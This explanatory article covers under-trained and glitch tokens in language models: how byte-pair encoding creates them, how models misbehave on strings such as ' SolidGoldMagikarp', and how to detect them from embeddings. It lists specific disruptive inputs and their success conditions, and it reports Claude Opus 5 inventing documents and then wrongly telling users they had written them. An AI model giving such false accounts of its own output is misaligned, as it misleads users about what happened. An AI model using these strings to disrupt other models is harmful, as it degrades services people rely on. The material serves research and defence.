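# Under-trained and glitch tokens as an attack surface in language models

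## What is an under-trained token, and how does one come to exist?

An under-trained token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that appeared so rarely in the training text that the model never learned a usable representation of it. An entry that never appeared there is called untrained. The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which are words, word parts, symbols and byte fragments, and all text must be converted into these tokens before a model can process it. Most vocabularies contain some under-trained tokens. When one appears in the input, the model may misread the sentence, loop or produce nonsense, and a token that has such an effect is called a glitch token.

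Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) brought the phenomenon to wide attention in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models could not repeat certain odd strings, including the username "SolidGoldMagikarp", for which ChatGPT returned "distribute". Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens systematically across many models in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Security researchers are also interested because text that reliably disrupts a model could be useful to an attacker.

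### From text to numbers

The program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number is the tokenizer. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5, whose tokenizer turns " the" into 290 and " token" into 6602, so that " the token" becomes the sequence 290, 6602. (The leading spaces belong to the tokens.)

The numbers are only labels. The model uses each one to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the open model GPT-J. All later computation starts from these embeddings. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them until, for ordinary tokens, related words have similar embeddings. At its final step, the model uses output embeddings to score every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. Some models use the same table for input and output embeddings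 ("tied" embeddings), and others keep two.

Developers first fix the vocabulary, usually from a sample of text, and then train the model, often on different or more carefully filtered text. Some vocabulary entries may therefore never occur in the training text.

### How a username becomes a token

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It began as a data-compression method in 1994, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words into smaller units. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, counts every pair of adjacent units in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Each join is recorded as a merge rule, and the finished tokenizer applies these rules in the same order to any new text.

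Suppose a sample contains only three different words: "kixo" 50 times, "kit" 20 times and "taxon" 10 times. "Kixo" is an invented username that appears often because its owner posts a lot.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences of the pair | "kixo" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k + i | 70 | ki, x, o |
| 2 | x + o | 60 | ki, xo |
| 3 | ki + xo | 50 | kixo |
| 4 | ki + t | 20 | kixo |

After three merges the username "kixo" is a single token, one merge before the ordinary word "kit". BPE counts only occurrences, so fifty posts by one person count as much as fifty posts by fifty people. Suppose the developers then leave this user's forum out of the text they use to train the model. That text may contain "kit" and "taxon" thousands of times but never "kixo". The vocabulary still has an entry for "kixo", with a number and an embedding, so a person who types the name into the finished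 model gives it a token that never appeared in its training text.

Something close to this seems to have happened with GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Readers of the original post on LessWrong, a discussion site, traced SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and several other names to the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by posting successive numbers. According to the programmer Simon Willison, another token, " davidjl" (number 23282), probably refers to davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), an attempt to find the origin of each string, attributes others to the back ends of online shops and to log files from games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program. One family of Japanese tokens apparently comes from an ice-cream chain's promotion inside a mobile game.

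Rumbelow and Watkins offered the mismatch as only a partial explanation. In their account, OpenAI built the tokenizer from scraped web content and then trained the models on more heavily curated text. For GPT-2 this remains an inference, since OpenAI's paper on the model doesn't mention a separate data set for the tokenizer. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a later LessWrong post, reports a search of a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Some of the strings do occur there, and the post doubts that filtering explains most of the list. For part of the list, it proposes a different cause in BPE itself, discussed below.

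### Why the embedding stays useless

Write $e_t$ for the input embedding of token $t$. At each training step the model processes a batch of text and the training program computes a loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model predicted each next token. The program then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. For $e_t$ that direction comes from a sum over the positions in the batch where $t$ stands:

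$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}=\sum_{i:\,x_i=t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that enters the network there. If $t$ is not in the batch, the sum has no terms and the embedding gets no learning signal from that step. A token absent from the whole training text therefore never gets one. Its embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrunken versions of them if the developers use weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, relied on this when they trained their own small models. They added three deliberately unused tokens to each vocabulary and used their unchanging embeddings as a reference for what "untrained" looks like.

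The rest of the network has meanwhile adapted to the trained embeddings, and no training example has prepared it for a vector left at its random initial value.

Output embeddings behave differently. Let $u_t$ be the output embedding of $t$, $g_i$ the model's final vector at position $i$, $p_i(t)$ the probability that the model gives to $t$ as the next token, and $y_i$ the token that really comes next. Then

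$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t}=\sum_{i}\bigl(p_i(t)-[y_i=t]\bigr)\,g_i$$

where the square bracket is 1 if $t$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise. This sum runs over every position, whether or not $t$ is anywhere in the text. For a token that is never the right answer the bracket is always 0, and each step pushes the token's score down a little further. The model thus gets a great deal of practice at not producing the token and none at reading it. A commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out what this means for tied embeddings, which GPT-2 has and GPT-J does not. With a single table, the pressure from the output side moves the input embedding as well, but the only information it carries is that the token never comes next.

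Tokens range continuously from untrained to well-trained, and there is no agreed number of occurrences below which a token counts as under-trained. Whether a string is under-trained also depends on the amount of training text. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* suggests that strings rare enough to cause trouble in GPT-2 probably occurred often enough in GPT-4's much larger training sets to be harmless.

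### One document, several tokens

GPT-2's tokenizer data is not public, so the history of the usernames in its vocabulary has to be inferred. The code model StarCoder2 can be examined more closely, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its long under-trained tokens to a single document. Chizhov and colleagues describe one of these tokens, number 48263 in a vocabulary of about 49,000. It looks like the name of a variable or method, and most of it is the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor" written without spaces and with "ipsum" misspelt as "ipum". Other code that uses the same placeholder would not produce the token unless it contained the same misspelling.

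BPE builds a long string from shorter pieces, each of which takes up a vocabulary entry, so a single file that repeats one long string often enough can fill a series of entries. Token 48263 is built from a tree of such pieces, many of which also show signs of under-training. If a piece occurs in $k$ code repositories, every longer token built from it occurs in at most $k$.

Under-trained tokens can arise without any filtering between the two stages if the tokenizer's sample is small and a few projects happen to be overrepresented in it. Chizhov and colleagues trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer for comparison on 36,052 files, drawn at random from the roughly 14.4 million they had collected for the model. Within the first 5,000 merges, the vocabulary had acquired "FHIR", "PHPFHIR" and similar entries from one PHP project, and these turned out to be under-trained.

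Code tokenizers differ, however, in which kinds of tokens are likely to be under-trained. The same researchers took the 2% of each vocabulary whose embeddings looked most like those of known untrained tokens and sorted them by type. In StarCoder2, 44% were full or partial names of variables and functions. In Qwen2.5 Coder, whose vocabulary is three times as large as StarCoder2's and has room for many languages, 93% were non-Latin words or characters. In CodeGemma, 61% were. These tokens were identified only by their embeddings, and their training history is unknown, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the kinds of tokens left under-trained depend on what a vocabulary's makers tried to cover.

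### Leftovers, bytes, placeholders and mistakes

Other under-trained tokens come from ordinary text, because BPE keeps every token it creates, even when later merges absorb nearly all its occurrences. In the example above, "ki" was the first and most frequent merge, but after the fourth merge every "ki" in the sample is inside "kixo" or "kit". The token will occur alone only if a new word such as "kin" appears. Sennrich and colleagues noted in a footnote that their vocabulary contained "safeguar", even though all its occurrences had been merged into "safeguard". In GPT-2 the best-known case is " practition". Longer tokens for "practitioner" and its plural absorb nearly every occurrence, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports only 13 examples of " practition" in the reconstructed training text, mostly misspellings and words broken across lines.

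*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these leftovers are. For each token, it counted how often the token survives on its own in a tokenized English web corpus ($F_1$) and how often it is merged into a longer token ($F_2$). It flagged a token if $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$ was low and its neighbours on at least one side came from a narrow set. For example, "includ" can be followed by almost nothing but "e", "ing", "es" or "ed". Between 4% and 10% of the English entries in six current tokenizers met both conditions. The paper used different thresholds for different kinds of tokenizer software, so the ranking of the six means little. A flagged token need not be under-trained, because in a corpus of about 171 billion tokens, even a token with a low ratio can appear on its own many times.

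Leftover tokens and odd documents often occur together. GPT-2's "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbered 40240, 40241 and 40242, so BPE created them in three successive merges. Presumably the shorter strings hardly ever occurred outside the longest one. If so, even a training text full of pages from the shop that used this string would contain only the longest token.

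Byte-level tokenization is another source of under-trained tokens. According to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025), most tokenizers now start from a set of 256 bytes, which lets them cover every possible text but means that individual tokens don't have to be valid text. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one to four bytes per character, and BPE merges bytes without regard to where a character ends. For example, the Chinese characters 大 and 天 share their first two bytes. A token made of just these two bytes is a partial UTF-8 token, which can't be displayed on its own. It is harmless as long as text keeps producing it, but once the common characters that begin with those bytes have their own tokens, it becomes a leftover that text rarely produces.

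Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. They are in the vocabulary only because the starting set includes every byte value, so they are a useful baseline. Rumbelow and Watkins listed the fifty tokens whose embeddings in GPT-J lie closest to the average of all embeddings. The list includes all thirteen of these bytes, along with " SolidGoldMagikarp", "StreamerBot" and " TheNitromeFan". This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that the usernames received about as much training as the thirteen bytes.

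Developers also add special tokens by hand. Some mark things such as the start of a message, while others are spare or filler entries that are untrained by design. CodeGemma has entries labelled as unused for later use, and GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens that only round its vocabulary up to 50,400, a more conveniently divisible number.

Configuration errors create the last kind, unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. Land and Bartolo test for them by turning a token back into text and running the tokenizer on the result. If the original token number does not come back, the token is unreachable. (The test does not work for partial UTF-8 tokens, which cannot be turned into text on their own.) Tokens can become unreachable when hand-added entries conflict with learned ones, or when a preparatory step changes the text before the merge rules apply. For example,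 if that step splits all numbers into single digits, a learned token for "2019" can never form. Because nobody can type an unreachable token, it gets no training and poses little danger to users. It matters only where someone can feed token numbers to a model directly.

### Evidence from reused tokenizers

If a gap between tokenizer data and training data creates under-trained tokens, a vocabulary should have more of them in a model that reuses it than in the model it was built for. Land and Bartolo give figures for two such pairs of models. For each model, they took roughly the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and tested whether the model could repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% where it should have appeared.

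| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed | Candidates tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 | 999 | 6.7% |
| GPT-J | from GPT-2 | 200 | 999 | 20.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | its own | 10 | 993 | 1.0% |
| OLMo v1.7 | from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 | 17.9% |

The number of confirmed tokens triples in the first pair and rises almost eighteenfold in the second. GPT-NeoX has by far the fewest. Its developers took the most care on this point, building the tokenizer from the same collection of text they used for training.

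These are natural experiments, however, and the models differ in more than their training text. They also differ in size and weight decay, GPT-2 XL has tied embeddings while GPT-J has separate ones, and a change in the tokenizer software may also have had an effect. A small test in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) shows how much such differences can matter. Three models with the same vocabulary were given a few examples of repetition and then 85 anomalous tokens to repeat. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of them, GPT-2 XL 43 and GPT-J 17. The two GPT-2 models share their tokenizer and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, their training text, so something other than data more than doubled the score.

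Model size is unlikely to explain the difference in the first pair. GPT-J is about four times as large as GPT-2 XL, so it should have had fewer failures, but it had three times as many. In the second pair, the model that borrowed its tokenizer is the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters against 20 billion. Size may account for some of the eighteenfold increase there, but probably not all of it. Together with the strings that people have traced to particular forums and files, both pairs suggest that a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data is very probably a main cause, though the exact ratios are less reliable.

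### Under-trained and glitch are different properties

An under-trained token appeared too rarely in training, while a glitch token makes a finished model go wrong when it is in the input. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) define glitch tokens purely by behaviour. A token qualifies if a model fails at any one of three tasks: repeating it, spelling it or counting its characters. They found 7,895 such tokens in seven models, without considering how often the tokens had occurred in training.

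A token can be under-trained without being a glitch token. GPT-2 XL correctly repeated half of the 85 anomalous strings, although a smaller related model failed to repeat the same strings. An unreachable token may have a completely random embedding and still never affect a conversation.

The reverse case, a glitch token that is not under-trained, is much more common, at least under the broad definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the three tasks on all 128,256 entries in the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B. It counted 22,026 glitch tokens, of which 11,733 failed at repetition and 5,447 failed only at counting characters. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in the model's predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The true number could be higher, since they tested only the most suspicious candidates, but it is unlikely that a sixth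 of the vocabulary was too rare to learn. Language models are known to miscount letters, because they receive tokens rather than individual letters. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model with the same tokenizer, had 15,878 glitch tokens, 28% fewer. A token's rarity in the tokenizer's data cannot explain that difference, because both models use the same tokenizer.

A model may also mishandle a token because the token occurred in too few contexts. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "bsite" and "ysics", it answered "website" and "physics". It could easily produce the fragments as parts of words but had trouble producing them alone. Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 tokens of this type as "merely confused", separate from 133 "truly weird" ones.

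The confirmed counts in the table above mix the two notions. Land and Bartolo select candidates by their embeddings, which give evidence about training, and confirm them by testing whether the model can repeat them, which measures behaviour. The counts therefore exclude a rare token that the model happens to copy correctly, and can include a token with an unusual embedding that fails for some reason other than under-training.

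## What do models do when they meet a glitch token?

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident while developing a method that searches for the input most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. The search runs through embedding space, so they wanted to see how that space is organised. They grouped the embeddings of all GPT-2's tokens with k-means clustering, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Many of the groups consisted of related words. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centre, the same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", usually for groups they didn't belong to.

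This happened because these tokens lay close to the average of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, however, Rumbelow and Watkins found in their follow-up that the odd tokens lie unusually far from the average. Web searches for the strings turned up nothing substantial, so they tried ChatGPT and got the answer "distribute".

### What GPT-3 answered

The researchers could not control randomness in ChatGPT, which seemed to change from day to day. For systematic tests, they switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and wrote twelve variants of a request to repeat a string. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0. At that setting, the model should always pick the highest-scoring token and give the same answer every time.

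Some of the answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you". Others contained an unrelated word, or another glitch token that the model could not repeat when asked for it directly. The model spelled out N-E-S-T-A-R-D when asked for "oreAndOnline", and once replied "You're a jerk" when asked for "StreamerBot". For " guiActiveUn", it produced "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot". The researchers estimated that about 15% of many thousands of answers contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that GPT models can repeat without trouble, but they never found out why.

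The alternating answers to " guiActiveUn" also show that temperature 0 did not guarantee the same output each time. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that an unfamiliar token leaves several continuations with almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determine which one is produced. Other substitutions were stable. According to a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse".

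A model can fail on a word that reaches it as a glitch token, yet handle the same word correctly when it is split into ordinary tokens. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "rawdownload" with and without quotation marks. Without them it answered correctly, and with them it answered "LL". Directly after a quotation mark, the tokenizer produces the single token "rawdownload", but after a space it produces two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". Li and colleagues found a similar case with text-davinci-003 and the game studio Nitrome. When the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", the model answered sensibly. Deleting one space turned the input into the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

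The stranger answers are easy to over-interpret, because the prompt can account for most of the drama. For example, one commenter gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor describes itself. The model described a powerful being that distributes its code across the universe. The same prompt without the tokens produced a similarly dramatic answer, "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential".

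On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, which could now repeat the strings. The GPT-3 models on OpenAI's test page for developers still failed. They observed this from outside OpenAI, and it is not known how the company did it. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's vocabulary. It had recently released tokenizer software with a new list of about 100,000 tokens, which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 use. A string without its own entry in the list is split into several shorter tokens, which are usually well-trained.

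The new vocabulary had glitch tokens too. Willison (2023) noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo repeated it as "justice". They took their test strings from each model's own vocabulary, so the username evidently had an entry in the new one. Willison (2025) describes similar failures in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two Chinese models with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which read " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression. These reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek are collections of examples, so they show that the failures continued after GPT-3 but not how common they were.

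### Five symptoms

Li and colleagues classified such failures in seven models, which use three vocabularies with 182,517 tokens in total. They ran each test five times at temperature 0. Three of the researchers separately sorted the responses to the glitch tokens, then agreed on five symptoms. The last column of the table gives each symptom's share of the faulty responses in the repetition task, as a range across the seven models.

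| Symptom | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B repeats the German word "wurden" as "werden" | 2–27% |
| Incapability | GPT-4, asked to spell a string of punctuation and a line break, answers that the string is empty | 0–1% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5-turbo spells "PostalCodesNL" as N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R | 1–16% |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5-turbo, asked to repeat "BundleOrNil", returns only the set phrase that introduces the answer | 16–28% |
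| Random characters | Mistral 7B answers a brace and a backslash with "^^^^" | 30–80% |

The share of each symptom depends heavily on the vocabulary and on the definitions. Li and colleagues apply the label "random characters" only to tokens that contain no letters. Such tokens made up 44% of the glitch tokens in GPT-3.5-turbo and 48% in GPT-4, but only 5–13% in the four models with a Llama-type tokenizer, which helps explain why the two OpenAI models show this symptom most. In the character-counting task, every failure counts as a hallucinatory completion because a wrong number fits no other category. Incapability occurred only in GPT-4.

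"Wurden" is one of the most common verb forms in German, and "werden" is another form of the same verb. A model that confuses them has made a small copying error, which is very different from responding with curry dishes.

Glitch tokens also made the models wordier. With no limit on length, responses to them averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

### Misreading a token and failing to write it

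To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it from its input embedding and then score its output embedding above all others. Either step can fail, and a failed repetition does not show which step failed.

For some tokens, the first step seems to have worked at least partly. In the comments under their follow-up, Watkins points out that text-davinci-003 listed words about Bitcoin for " gmaxwell", apparently the username of a Bitcoin developer, and words about space and engineering for "SpaceEngineers". The input embeddings of these two tokens must therefore have carried some information about the strings' meaning, even though the GPT-3 models had trouble repeating them. For " attRot", the name of an obscure variable in Kerbal Space Program, the same request produced words about gods and mythology, which looks like a misreading. ChatGPT sometimes repeated the beginning of a long glitch token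 correctly and broke off where a shorter glitch token inside it began. It could hardly have done this without some record of the string's spelling.

Failures of the second step have a possible geometric explanation. The score of a candidate token $r$ is the product $u_r\cdot g$ of its output embedding and the model's final vector. Suppose the model has correctly identified the token $s$ that it should repeat, and $g$ points exactly in the direction of $u_s$. Another token $r$ still gets the higher score if

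$$u_r\cdot u_s>u_s\cdot u_s,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \lVert u_r\rVert\cos\theta>\lVert u_s\rVert,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two output embeddings. A token with a longer embedding in a similar direction then wins every time, and the model cannot produce $s$ by aiming straight at it. This would account for a substitution as stable as "distribute". OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings, however, so outsiders could not check whether it was the reason.

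ChatGPT most often failed by stopping after the opening quotation mark. A reply under the follow-up suggests that the model was producing the end-of-document token instead of the string. That too would be a failure of output, though a misreading could equally have caused it.

### What changes inside the model

Language models have a stack of layers between the input and output embeddings, and Llama 2 7B has 32 of them. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared what happens in these layers for glitch tokens and normal tokens in *GlitchProber* (2024).

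They first asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens. It failed on 6,425, and they compared these with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens that it had repeated correctly. For each token they recorded three measures. One was the attention pattern, meaning the weights that the current position gives to earlier ones. The other two, the "gate" $\sigma(Z_1)$ and the "data" $Z_2$, are the factors that the feed-forward step multiplies together element by element:

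$$\tilde Z=\sigma(Z_1)\odot Z_2$$

All of these measurements come from the model's first pass over the prompt, before it had written any of its answer, so the abnormal values did not result from the model reading its own wrong output.

In Llama 2, attention weights for normal tokens clustered at low values in a fairly smooth distribution, while those for glitch tokens were irregular and spread out. When reduced to two dimensions and plotted, the feed-forward values formed a compact cloud for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in each layer by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The gap was largest in the last 13 layers (19 to 31). Two other models gave similar results. In one example from Qwen-7B-Chat, attention weights fell mostly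 between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and were concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the network. This may be right, but their comparison alone does not establish it. The last layers prepare the output, and the researchers chose the two groups by whether the output was correct, so these layers would probably differ whatever caused the failure. The groups probably also contain different kinds of strings. In the same Llama model, Li and colleagues found that 46% of glitch tokens contained characters outside the basic English set, such as accented letters. A random sample of normal tokens presumably has fewer of these, so some of the gap may reflect how unusual the strings are.

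The same paper's repair method gives better evidence of a cause, because it intervenes on the abnormal values. It pushes selected feed-forward values towards their normal range (in Llama 2, in layers 19 to 28), and on average about half of the glitch tokens in five models then passed the test. Changing the values should have made little difference if they were only a side effect, so they are probably part of the route by which a fault reaches the output. The fault can start earlier, since a bad input embedding enters the network before the first layer, and the tokens that stayed broken may fail in some other way.

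### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

A model can produce equally strange output without any unusual token in its input. In late July 2026, users found that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to the message "see the below —" with a long text they hadn't asked for, such as part of a story, a request to rewrite one, or an invented conversation between a user and an assistant. Some users thought they were seeing other people's private messages.

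The LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* proposes that the model treats the user's message as incomplete and continues writing it. This is how a base model behaves, having been trained only to continue text and not yet to act as an assistant. When users asked Opus 5 why it had written such a text, it consistently said that they had written it. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, describes several hundred such responses and also thinks a leak very unlikely. Many of the responses contained details of Nicholls's life and work from Claude's saved memory, and even the supposed user messages were full of Claude's favourite phrases.

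The only data on how often the phrase works come from comments under the LessWrong post. One user got the effect about 70% of the time with the model's reasoning set to low or medium. Another failed to get it in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website, but succeeded through the programming interface (API).

Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, measures the model's response to a related kind of input: messages consisting only of punctuation, mainly marks from Markdown, a simple notation for formatting documents. It reports 649 calls through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's own API. With no other instructions, "##", which introduces a heading, produced 1,849 tokens of output on average, and "---", which draws a dividing line, produced 1,326. Two dashes, which have no such function, produced 96,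 usually a remark that the message looked empty. Output length also varied between identical calls, from 17 to 4,867 tokens across ten calls with "---".

Through Anthropic's API, the effect of "---" depended on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that come before the user's message:

| Conditions for the input "---" | Responses that were invented documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7–10 of 12 |
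| One sentence calling the model a helpful assistant, reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| Reasoning on, no system prompt | 10 of 12 |
| Minimal system prompt and reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
| System prompt stating that the model is chatting with a user | 0 of 24 |

These are small samples from one person's blog, and Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis. A second model, from OpenAI, checked the work and rejected two of the findings. The author has published the raw responses, and the difference between the first and last rows is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

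Several observations rule out an under-trained token as the explanation. The words "see", "the" and "below" and the dash are among the most frequent units in English text, so the model has had ample data to learn their embeddings. It also interprets them correctly, writing a proof when the message mentions a maths proof below. When the prompt was the opening of a web page's settings, ending in the word "post", some responses began with "_id" or "_title". These continuations form valid setting names such as "post_id", so the model must have read the token correctly. Finally, adding one sentence of context reduced the invented documents to zero, although the embedding of "---" was unchanged. The error lies in how the model determines where the user's message ends and its own reply should begin.

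The blog also recorded a run in which the model drafted a suitable reply asking for clarification, then looped, writing "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, among other short lines, before it delivered the reply. A loop or a burst of nonsense is therefore weak evidence of a glitch token unless tests also show that the failure recurs with a particular token across prompts and disappears when the same text is tokenized differently.

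Nicholls has been unable to trigger the effect reliably on Opus 5 since 2 August and suspects that Anthropic patched it. Anthropic had not commented publicly when the essay appeared.

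## How can these tokens be found in a model's weights?

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can look for under-trained tokens in the embedding tables before prompting the model. *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Land and Bartolo, describes a three-step method. They first check the tokenizer for entries that ordinary text cannot produce. They then rank the remaining tokens by an indicator, a number that can be calculated from the embeddings with very little computing. Finally, they prompt the model with only the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious.

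### Checking the tokenizer

The first step needs only the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo find unreachable tokens with the round-trip test described earlier. They set these aside, along with partial UTF-8 tokens, because automatically generated prompts cannot test either kind. They list special tokens separately, recognising them by their angle or square brackets.

This simple check found that more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R and R+ models were unreachable. The tokens' embeddings also looked clearly untrained.

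Checking the tokenizer and checking the weights sometimes give different results. The tokenizer of the open model OLMo has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them seem to have occurred in training. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software. StableLM2 had the reverse problem. Its developers had added a step that splits numbers into single digits, which should have made the old multi-digit tokens unreachable. The embeddings of those tokens looked untrained, but a configuration error meant the tokenizer could still produce them. Anyone using that version could have fed the model tokens it had never been trained on by typing a number.

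### The length of an input embedding

For models with separate input and output embedding tables, the indicator is the length of the token's input embedding, $\lVert e_t\rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A short embedding suggests that the token may be under-trained.

The reason lies in weight decay, the only thing that changes a token's input embedding in a training step without that token. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay setting $\lambda$, a common form of decay multiplies the embedding by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. After $N$ steps without the token, its length is

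$$\lVert e_t^{(N)}\rVert=(1-\eta\lambda)^N\,\lVert e_t^{(0)}\rVert\approx e^{-\eta\lambda N}\,\lVert e_t^{(0)}\rVert .$$

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the embedding's length. Over 500,000 steps, the exponent adds up to $0.0003\times0.1\times500{,}000=15$, so the embedding shrinks to $e^{-15}$, or about three ten-millionths, of its original length.

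The result depends heavily on the training settings. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If it averages half the starting value, the factor is $e^{-7.5}$, or about 0.0006. With the original rate but only 50,000 steps, the factor is $e^{-1.5}$, and the embedding keeps 22% of its length.

The same arithmetic suggests why length can also separate rare tokens from very rare ones. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay halves what the model has learned about an absent token in about 23,000 steps. If a token appears every hundred steps, training rebuilds its embedding long before then. If it appears only twice in the whole run, its embedding loses most of what it gained.

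### The direction of an output embedding

The length of a token's embedding is a poor indicator of under-training when a model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, because training still changes the embeddings of unseen tokens through the output layer. Land and Bartolo use the embedding's direction instead.

For a token $t$ that is never the right answer, the output gradient given earlier leads to the update

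$$u_t\leftarrow u_t-\eta\sum_i p_i(t)\,g_i .$$

The model's final vectors $g_i$ are the same for every token in the vocabulary. Only the probabilities $p_i(t)$ differ, and for unseen tokens these are all small and probably follow similar patterns. All unseen tokens' embeddings should therefore move away from roughly the same average of the $g_i$. The embeddings start at different random values, but after enough steps the shared movement outweighs these initial differences and they point in similar directions. Land and Bartolo present this explanation as a working hypothesis.

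To use it, they need a few tokens that are almost certainly untrained. Suitable ones include placeholders labelled as unused, bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, and rows of the table beyond the end of the vocabulary. If $R$ is this set of reference tokens, their mean is

$$u_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}u_r ,$$

and the indicator for token $t$ is its cosine distance from that mean:

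$$C(t)=1-\frac{u_t\cdot u_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert u_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and two unused placeholders had the output embeddings (−2, 4) and (−4, 4). Their mean is (−3, 4), which has length 5. A token at (−4, 3) also has length 5, and its distance from the mean is $1-(12+12)/25=0.04$, so it goes near the top of the list. A token at (4, 3) has a distance of $1-(-12+12)/25=1$, which gives no reason to suspect it. Doubling (−4, 3) to (−8, 6) would leave the distance at 0.04, because the formula ignores length.

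The formula may be less reliable when training pushes all output embeddings in a common direction, including those of well-trained tokens. In Google's Gemma models, the embeddings are all very similar. Land and Bartolo tried to correct for this by subtracting the average embedding, or by removing the single direction in which the embeddings vary most. In Gemma 2B, the plain formula led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, subtracting the average led to 3,310, and removing the direction led to 2,889. In Command R, both corrections led to slightly fewer tokens than the plain formula. Because neither correction gave a consistent gain, they kept the plain formula.

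### Prompting the suspects

The indicator ranks tokens but has no natural cutoff, so the last step tests the top 2% of tokens on the model itself. Land and Bartolo wrote three prompts that should make almost any model produce the token being tested. The first describes a device that repeats its input, with many identical examples. The second is a question about the meaning of a phrase, where the expected answer begins with that phrase. The third repeats the token over and over.

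For each prompt, the model generates three tokens at temperature 0, and the test records the probability of the candidate at each position. The candidate counts as confirmed only if

$$\max_{k,j}\;p_{k,j}(t)<0.01,$$

where $k$ runs over the three prompts and $j$ over the three positions. A single probability of 1% or more anywhere is enough to clear it. The prompts also differ in their quotation marks and spacing, because a model that prefers the same string without its leading space would otherwise seem to fail.

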